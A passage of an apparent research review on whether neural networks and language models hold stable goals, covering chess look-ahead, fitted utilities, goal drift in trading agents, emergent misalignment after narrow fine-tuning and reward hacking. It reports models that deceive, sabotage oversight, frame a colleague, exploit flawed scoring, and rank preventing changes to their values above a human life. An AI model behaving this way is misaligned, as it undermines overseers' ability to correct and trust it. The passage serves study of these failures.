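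For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version could not. They made a small change to each position that altered the network's preferred move but made little difference to the weaker network. They then copied ("patched") activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time, which was possible because the network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. At one layer, it reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower its probability from, say, 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first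 move lands, would typically lower it only to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the square of this later move to the square of the first move. Blocking this connection by setting a single number in that component to zero lowered the correct move's probability from 50% to 18% or less in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

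These results are good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions that the network gets right. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely, and they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tests whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as we would expect if it were comparing where the two lines lead. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the evidence at that distance was weak. The mechanism varied with the type of position. For example, one component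 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another in lines that did not.

Cruz says these experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing it on chess with slightly different rules. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because a network that plans using the ordinary rules stored in its weights would also fail.

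### Winning moves that the network drops

Even when a network looks ahead correctly, it may not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of the Leela network into its output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. In all of them, the network could play the rest of the solution if someone made the right moves for it up to that point.

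Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The network failed because of the kind of move the puzzles required. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Its middle layers gave more weight to attacking moves, but its last layers increasingly favoured safe ones.

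To test whether this preference for safety caused the errors, the researchers steered the network by changing its activations. They calculated which change would make the network give less weight to reducing the threats a player faces, as scored by a standard measure from another chess program. They based this calculation on positions from ordinary play, not puzzles. The change recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 lost solutions when applied at a layer close to the output. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

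This is convincing evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but the recovery rate may overstate its role. Aggressive moves are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so making the network more aggressive should help for other reasons too. In the broader set, the steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

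The errors conflicted with the training objective. When the researchers ran the search that produces the network's training targets on the lost puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search went to the winning move. These positions were probably absent from the network's training. The final layer greatly improves ordinary play. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268, and the version without the last layer was rated 1,670. The preference for safety therefore looks like a heuristic that usually helps the network win, and that the network still applies when it doesn't help.

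The network also has a second output, which estimates a player's chances of winning. The researchers applied it to the positions after the winning move and after the move the network preferred. In 97.0% of the lost puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move more highly. Choosing the higher-rated move would have corrected those errors, but the network does not choose its moves that way. It represents future moves and can evaluate the resulting positions, yet on the mechanistic reading it is still not a utility maximiser in these puzzles.

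### Why planning does not fix the goal

None of the tests of planning in Sokoban or chess separated the intended goal from a proxy. Even the largest Sokoban levels had the same kind of targets as the training levels, so they tested how far the network could plan but not which goal it was pursuing. Every target has the same colour in the input to the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, and the weights that start a path backwards from a target respond to that colour. The network might therefore start a path from any square of that colour, even one where a box would earn no reward.

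An experimenter could test this by training a network on levels where every target is both pink and next to a wall, then giving it levels with pink squares in the open and grey squares next to walls. Before the agent moved, the path channels would show where its plans ended. Plans ending at pink squares would suggest that it was aiming for a colour, and plans ending at grey squares would suggest that it was aiming for a position. A destination that changed with some irrelevant feature of the level would suggest separate heuristics. The test could also distinguish two kinds of failure that look the same in the agent's behaviour. A stalled agent may have a path that traces back from the right square but fades before it reaches the box, or it may have no destination at all, and only the second would support the view that agents pursue no goal when they fail.

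The maze experiments give some reason to expect that an agent's destination can change while its ability to reach it survives. After the researchers raised a single activation, the agent often went to a place with no cheese, though it had only ever been rewarded for reaching cheese. Whatever part of the network finds the route can evidently work with more than one destination. If a distribution shift changes the cue that sets the destination, an agent like this should competently pursue the wrong one, at least within the distances its planning can handle. An agent that relied on stored rules would be more likely to get stuck.

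## Whether language models' preferences hold when the context changes

Researchers can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, which they can't do with a maze agent. They can then check whether one utility function fits thousands of its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* and found that a utility function fit larger models' answers better. Later studies placed similar questions in new settings or gave models a chance to act on their preferences, and only part of the fitted function carried over.

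### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They described two outcomes at a time and asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they tested a selection, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or had been compared few times. They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options, then calculated how often the model chose each outcome in a pair.

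To these proportions they fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Suppose a language model assigns a horse a mean utility of 1.5, a kayak 0.5 and ten dollars −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. It would choose the horse over the kayak with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, and the kayak over the ten dollars equally often. These utilities also imply that it would choose the horse over the ten dollars with probability $\Phi(2)$, or 98%. If it chose the horse over the money only half the time, these utilities could not fit its answers.

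The variances let the Thurstonian model fit inconsistent answers. If the kayak's variance were 3.5 instead of 0.5, the agent would choose it over the ten dollars only 69% of the time, even with the same mean utility. An agent can therefore change its answer often and still fit a utility function of this kind.

### How coherence changes with scale

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices more accurately in larger models. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choice. Larger models also gave the same answer more often when the researchers repeated a question or swapped the order of its options.

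The researchers then tested whether the models valued gambles as expected-utility theory requires. They treated a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, as an outcome and fitted a utility to it. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −0.4, the gamble should have a utility of 0.3. The gap between the fitted utility and the one the theory requires shrank as models improved. It also shrank for outcomes with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should be an average over the possible winners. These tests go further than Brown and Young's maze experiments, which tested only how agents ranked objects. However, a model that has learned to calculate expected values could apply the rule when answering a questionnaire without using it anywhere else.

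The researchers also tested whether the utilities predict the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models, though this doesn't show that the models use the utilities.

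### Rewording the questions

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, and relabelled the options "Red" and "Blue". They also put the questions after long records of software work. The utilities correlated strongly across all versions.

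The order of the options did matter in some pairs. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this when they are indifferent, and show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. That supports the averaging, but one of Thornley's preferential gaps could produce the same pattern. An experimenter could tell a gap from indifference by slightly improving one option, as with the extra dollar and the Fabergé egg.

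A more serious doubt is about what the question asks. The state of the world "implied" by an observation includes everything the observation suggests. If doctors save ten people from cholera in Switzerland, there has probably been an outbreak in a country that rarely has one. Someone could think this is worse news than the same report from a country where cholera is common, without valuing Swiss lives less.

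The doubt matters most for the paper's best-known results, which are exchange rates between lives. For each good $X$, such as lives saved in a given country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, though the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

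One critic reworded the question to make GPT-4o choose which event to bring about, and found much weaker preferences between nationalities. Mazeika replied that the researchers had meant to compare states of the world implied by news. He agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. In his view, the models still have utilities in a meaningful sense, but these depend on how much computation a model can use on a question. This concession matters for predicting a model's behaviour, because the amount of reasoning varies from one use to another.

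### The same choices in a writing task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task itself, rather than just translating the question or changing its labels. They told models to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the answers with those given to the question alone. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The five models, which included Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices in total.

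In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how interesting their cultures are. Changing the writing task significantly altered a larger Llama model's choices in 37% of the comparisons between contexts. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10% of tests, and changing the randomness of the model's sampling did so in 5%.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, and the power or survival of AI systems. Each model compared every pair in every context, ten times in each order. The broad ranking held across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. For example, models that ranked curing Alzheimer's disease far above a small sum of money in the news article context also did so in the Reddit context. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.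 Rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, there were six world regions, out of seven, for which it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety evaluator who used only the bare question would have missed this preference.

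The changes also followed a pattern. In the country experiment, all five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. Random variation would not move every model in the same direction. The pattern fits context-dependent heuristics better than an agent with no consistent preferences.

It is less clear whether the contexts changed the models' preferences or their guesses about what users expected, and Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. A speechwriter may put different priorities in speeches for different clients without changing her own views, and a model may likewise choose what suits a Reddit post. Its choices would then fit a simple utility function that includes the audience, just as a mouse's choices may fit one that includes hunger. Either way, utilities fitted to choices made without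 context would mispredict some of the choices made with it. The contexts were also not far from the models' training data, which includes large amounts of news and online discussion, so the experiment leaves open what would happen in unfamiliar ones.

### What a shift in utilities does to a trade-off

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how the ratio between the utilities of two outcomes changed with context. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context, which makes the ratios comparable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The ratio typically differed between two contexts by a factor of about 1.55. For money and human life, the largest ratio was 1.89 times the smallest.

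Unlike these ratios, Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates count units of each good, and a modest change in utilities can change the number of units much more. Suppose $a_X$ is 1 for both countries, one Japanese life has a utility of 4, and one American life has a utility of 1.7. If $N$ American lives are equal to one Japanese life, then $\ln N + 1.7 = 4$, so $N = e^{2.3}$, or about ten. In the table, the ratio of the two utilities varies while the utility of a Japanese life stays at 4.

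| Ratio of Japanese to American utility | Utility of one American life | American lives equal to one Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratio | 1.70 | 10 |
| 1.55 times larger | 1.10 | 18 |
| 1.55 times smaller | 2.64 | 4 |
| 2.47 times larger | 0.69 | 27 |
| 2.47 times smaller | 4.20 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the model values an American life slightly more than a Japanese one, so the claimed bias has reversed. The example changes only one utility and keeps the slope of the curves fixed, whereas a real change of context might alter both utilities or the slope. But it shows why a statement such as "this model trades ten American lives for one Japanese life" needs to specify the context.

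The figure of 2.47 somewhat overstates the effect of context. The largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed, and a ratio becomes unstable when the utility it divides by is close to zero. The significant changes in rank are better evidence because they don't depend on such ratios.

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but a model could become both more coherent within each context and more variable between contexts. The mouse that follows different cues in white and grey rooms is coherent within each room but behaves differently between them.

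### More and less of the same thing

A model that prefers one outcome to another should usually still prefer it when that outcome gets better. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this on 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They used seven versions of each outcome, with the original in the middle, and each version had more of the feature that made the outcome desirable than the one before. For example, the versions of an outcome about free speech might run from a slight loosening of censorship to full protection for the press.

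When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare each version with 30 other outcomes. As an outcome improves, a model should never choose it less often over the same alternative. This held for only 59.5% of the combinations of outcome and alternative, averaged over 16 model configurations. In the rest, the model chose at least one better version less often than a worse one.

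This test is demanding because one small dip among six steps counts as a failure. If each step independently had a 92% chance of being in the right order, about 60% of ladders would pass. The overall trend was usually upward, and a version's place on the ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back. So the models responded to improvements, but not in perfect order. A dip from 50% to 48% isn't a cycle, and an agent with a stable but noisy utility function would produce some dips like that.

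The test can also be too lenient. A model that ignored the improvements would pass, because it would choose the ladder outcome equally often at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices changed unusually little as the outcomes improved. It may have strongly preferred the alternatives to anything on the ladders, or the reverse, or it may have been insensitive to the differences between steps.

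Pass rates did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%, from smallest to largest. With reasoning, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that their results do not support Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale. However, three models from one family are weak evidence against a trend across many, and the two studies test different kinds of consistency. A rough ranking can be enough to remove cycles among very different outcomes, but passing the ladders requires a model to rank small differences consistently. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the broad order was stable while the details were not.

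### Coherent preferences and inconsistent errors

The finding that larger models have more coherent preferences need not conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent as models reason or act for longer, because the two findings concern different properties. Preference coherence is whether a model's answers to different questions fit one ranking, while error-incoherence is how much of its error comes from variation between attempts at the same question.

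A language model's choices can fit a Thurstonian model closely and still have high error-incoherence. Suppose it chooses $x$ over $y$ 70% of the time, $y$ over $z$ 70% of the time, and $x$ over $z$ 85% of the time. A Thurstonian model with equal variances and equal gaps between the mean utilities fits these figures almost exactly. Suppose also that $x$ and $y$ are the options in a test question and $x$ is correct. The language model is right on 70% of attempts, so its error-incoherence under the Brier version of the measure is also 70%. Most of its error therefore comes from variation that the Thurstonian model treats as noise around a stable ranking.

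Mazeika and colleagues' method therefore tolerates much of what Hägele and colleagues measured. This only partly explains why the two sets of results differ, since larger models also gave more consistent answers to repeated questions about preferences. The other part of the explanation is that Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues' strongest result came from long chains of reasoning and action. The results agree on the most similar tasks, since Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, which took little reasoning.

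One trend concerns model size and the other concerns task length, so both can hold for the same model. Small variations also add up in a long task. If a model picks its preferred option 95% of the time and faces 20 independent choices, it will do so every time in only 36% of attempts. Most of its attempts would therefore depart from the path its ranking favours, even if that ranking stayed the same at every step.

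### From stated preferences to action

In all these experiments, the models' choices did not affect the outcomes they chose between. In 2025, Gu and colleagues tried to compare models' stated preferences with their revealed ones, meaning those shown by their choices. They asked models about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them a scenario in which they controlled a runaway trolley. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the two sets of answers diverged substantially. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the trolley was hypothetical too. The comparison is therefore further evidence that context affects models' answers, but it is little evidence of how they would act.

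Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model might have to choose between converting ten temperatures to Celsius and converting 20, and then do the conversions. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, so Mazeika and colleagues' main finding about scale also holds when choices have this small consequence.

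Choosing a task is still close to answering a questionnaire, since the model picks between two descriptions. An agent that values an outcome should also pursue it by other means when it can. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices among policies and among lives saved across religions, countries and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome was sometimes high and sometimes low in that model's own ranking.

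Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap in utility between the outcomes did not change this, and entries written to save 1,000 lives were no better than entries for a competition with no stated prize. When the models were told directly how important it was to do well, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons, so they could have written better.

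One explanation is that the models did not believe the sponsor would pay, in which case an expected-utility maximiser would have no reason to try harder. Training may also have taught them to work equally hard for every cause. However, the stated consequences had some effect. When the prize was funding for something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with those written for a competition with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. A learned reaction to harmful requests could therefore explain the result without any general tendency to promote preferred outcomes.

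According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found a similar division in *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026). Models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may also fail to carry over to dealings with other agents. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared simple one-off decisions with strategic games. In the one-off decisions, models gave much more weight to the environment, and more to their partner's payoff, than they did in the games.

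A model's stable answer to a hypothetical choice is fairly good evidence of how it will choose between similar descriptions in a similar setting, but much weaker evidence that it will work towards the outcome it named. The model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned which ones people generally consider better, and use that knowledge only when asked to compare them. An experimenter could test whether a model works towards an outcome it ranks highly by giving it several ways to bring that outcome about, removing the easiest one, and checking whether it takes another without being prompted.

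## Whether language agents keep a goal through long tasks and further training

Language agents are usually given their goal in writing, so researchers can put an agent under pressure and measure how far its actions still serve that goal. They can also train the model further on a narrow task and see how its behaviour changes on other tasks.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its instructed goal as a task goes on. Each agent managed investments for a fictional firm. The researchers used its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any other message) to instruct it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. A different group of stocks suited each goal, and the agent could trade once per simulated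 quarter. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

In one setting, the agent spent 30 quarters reading emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rivals that had succeeded with the opposite strategy. Once it bought the wrong stocks, it also read articles praising the new direction. None of the messages contained an instruction to change its goal. In another setting, the researchers used the system prompt to tell the agent to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its main goal of cutting emissions, and then to switch back. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the agent on the ten quarters that followed.

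They measured drift in two ways:

$$D_{\text{action}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e), \qquad D_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e-\psi_b)$$

$\phi$ is the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio in the wrong ones. The subscript $e$ marks the run under test, and $b$ marks a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal. If an agent invests 90% of its money correctly in the baseline run and 65% under pressure, its drift through action is 0.25. If the wrong stocks make up 10% of its final portfolio in the baseline run and 30% under pressure, its drift through inaction is 0.2. Because the formulas set negative differences to zero before averaging, random variation alone can produce a small positive score.

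When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure caused drift of 0.51 to 0.93 away from profit and 0.25 to 0.37 away from cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. The capable models may have read the shorter prompt as leaving room for the stakeholders' wishes, as a human manager might. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show, also caused more drift than blunt demands. So an agent that drifts from its instructions may be acting on the same trained disposition throughout.

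Returning to the original goal after a temporary one was harder, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, but after the longest temporary phase it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold. The other models also drifted more through inaction than through action.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of replies replaced. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Such copying is a heuristic, but it can look like loyalty to a goal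 because it keeps the agent buying the right stocks under steady pressure. After the goal changes, the same heuristic keeps the agent holding stocks that no longer fit it.

### Drift that newer models inherit

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When clearly told to maximise profit, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, whereas GPT-4o mini still drifted.

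The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. Most models also varied considerably between runs, as we might expect from Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent over longer tasks.

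In a further test, each model worked towards profit for 15 quarters, after which the researchers edited its system prompt to call for lower emissions. The edit removed the old instruction but left the record of the model's actions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually did. Hybrid strategies were very rare. The models that failed to switch kept pursuing profit competently and consistently, although that goal no longer appeared in their instructions. An observer who watched only the first 15 quarters could not have told them apart from the models that switched.

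The effect also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a hospital simulation in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure to treat the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting agent, most models recovered much better than they had in the trading task. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models may also have been more inclined to pursue one goal than the other.

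These experiments tested goals given as instructions. An instructed goal is part of the agent's input, so the agent can abandon it without any change to its weights. Arike and colleagues note that they did not test goals acquired in training. Evidence about trained goals comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's weights and then question it without assigning a goal.

### What narrow training changes elsewhere

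In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original controls. One model was trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another was trained on the same flawed answers, but the users had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the 2025 tests, so flawed code alone did not explain the effect.

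OpenAI researchers found the same effect in the company's models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching good advice did not. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training draws on a representation of misconduct the model already has.

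As with the mouse that never saw cheese and light apart, a model can fit the training data in more than one way. The narrow solution is to write flawed code, and the general one is to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A research update from the same project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects. To produce them, the researchers had to penalise changes in behaviour outside medicine, because the inductive bias of training otherwise favoured the general solution.

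Low rates of misalignment should also be compared with the rates after harmless training, because almost any training can disturb a model's behaviour. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, researchers trained models on harmless data about aesthetic or scatological preferences. A language model classified 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to be malicious, although the effect of harmless training cannot explain much higher rates.

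### Misconduct that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can disappear from ordinary tests and return when a question resembles the training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money quickly in the maritime industry, as were 8.7% of its replies to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

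The cue can also be the format of the answer. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. The format does not change the consequences of recommending a crime, so it plays the same role as wall colour in the mouse's rooms.

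This also weakens one of the 2025 controls. GPT-4.1 trained on flawed code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came inside a similar request from a teacher. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

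Later training on good data seems to remove misalignment quickly, but some can remain. Wang and colleagues reduced their insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 examples of good conversation brought GPT-4o's misalignment rate close to zero on plain questions. With the Python format, the rate was still 0.41%, about ten times higher. This remaining misalignment is small, but it resembles the maze agents' preference for an earlier goal, which persisted after training on a new one.

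### Cheating that spreads

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's coding training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Anthropic was studying its own models, and outsiders had no access to the models' weights or the full training system.

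Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore tried to reproduce it with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on programming problems with deliberate flaws in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. In another, the prompt did not mention the flaws, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them.

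With the descriptions in the prompt, every model learned to cheat in most runs. In the four runs with the most serious misconduct, misalignment averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% over six tests. With the documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat, and their averages ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Rates differed greatly between tests. In the run that averaged 12.8%, the rate was 65% in a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points.

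As a control, Golechha and colleagues gave models identical training with the flaws removed. The larger Olmo model became clearly more misaligned than its control after learning to cheat from the documents. The smaller model's result was less clear, because its control also drifted towards misalignment. GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned in a version that combined the documents with the prompts. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their own models. Golechha and colleagues conclude that training consistently produced cheating but did not consistently produce wider misalignment.

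Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect. After learning to cheat on real coding problems, their model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more likely to deceive, make things up and sabotage oversight. If it had acquired a general goal of doing harm, it should also have given malicious answers on the main test.

### A goal, a character or a set of cues

These results may occur because training gives the model a new general goal, changes the character it plays, or teaches it to misbehave in response to certain cues. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

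| What training changed | Unrelated questions | Cues from the training data | When one method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general goal | Misconduct that serves one end | Little extra effect | The model tries another method |
| The character it plays | Misconduct in a recognisable style | More misconduct if the cue evokes the character | Depends on the character |
| Responses to cues | Little misconduct | A strong effect, even from irrelevant cues | The model does not look for another method |

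Part of the evidence for a change of character comes from the networks' activations. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates activations into features. The feature with the most control over misalignment responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona while working out their answers.

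*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web documents that best matched these features included stories about villains and domination. This explains why training on flawed code could lead a model to praise Nazis, which fits a villainous character but doesn't help with writing flawed code.

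It is less clear that each model adopts one character. Several features that Wang and colleagues found represent sarcasm or satire, and no single feature's effect matched any trained model's pattern of misconduct. Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model also gave incompatible accounts of who it was.

Cues in a prompt can affect which character a trained model adopts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Developers use prompts like this to make odd behaviour seem acceptable during training, in the hope that it will not spread. When the researchers later asked the models their names in the unusual format of the training questions, most rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt, but did so almost every time with it. They also claimed to be Hitler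 at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. A model that followed the meaning of that instruction would have done the opposite, so the similar wording must have acted as a cue. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different training prompt had this effect only when the later wording was very close to it.

Narrow training seems to strengthen tendencies that a model already has, and the context then determines how far they show. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifted activations in similar ways for training prompts and unrelated questions. If models had learned only to respond to cues, the shift should have been much weaker on the unrelated questions. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training also helped to predict how misaligned its answers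 would be afterwards.

The evidence that these models have a new general goal is weaker. Most of these tests collect answers to questions, and a model can answer as a villain would without pursuing any outcome. The tests also rarely block one method to see whether the model finds another.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

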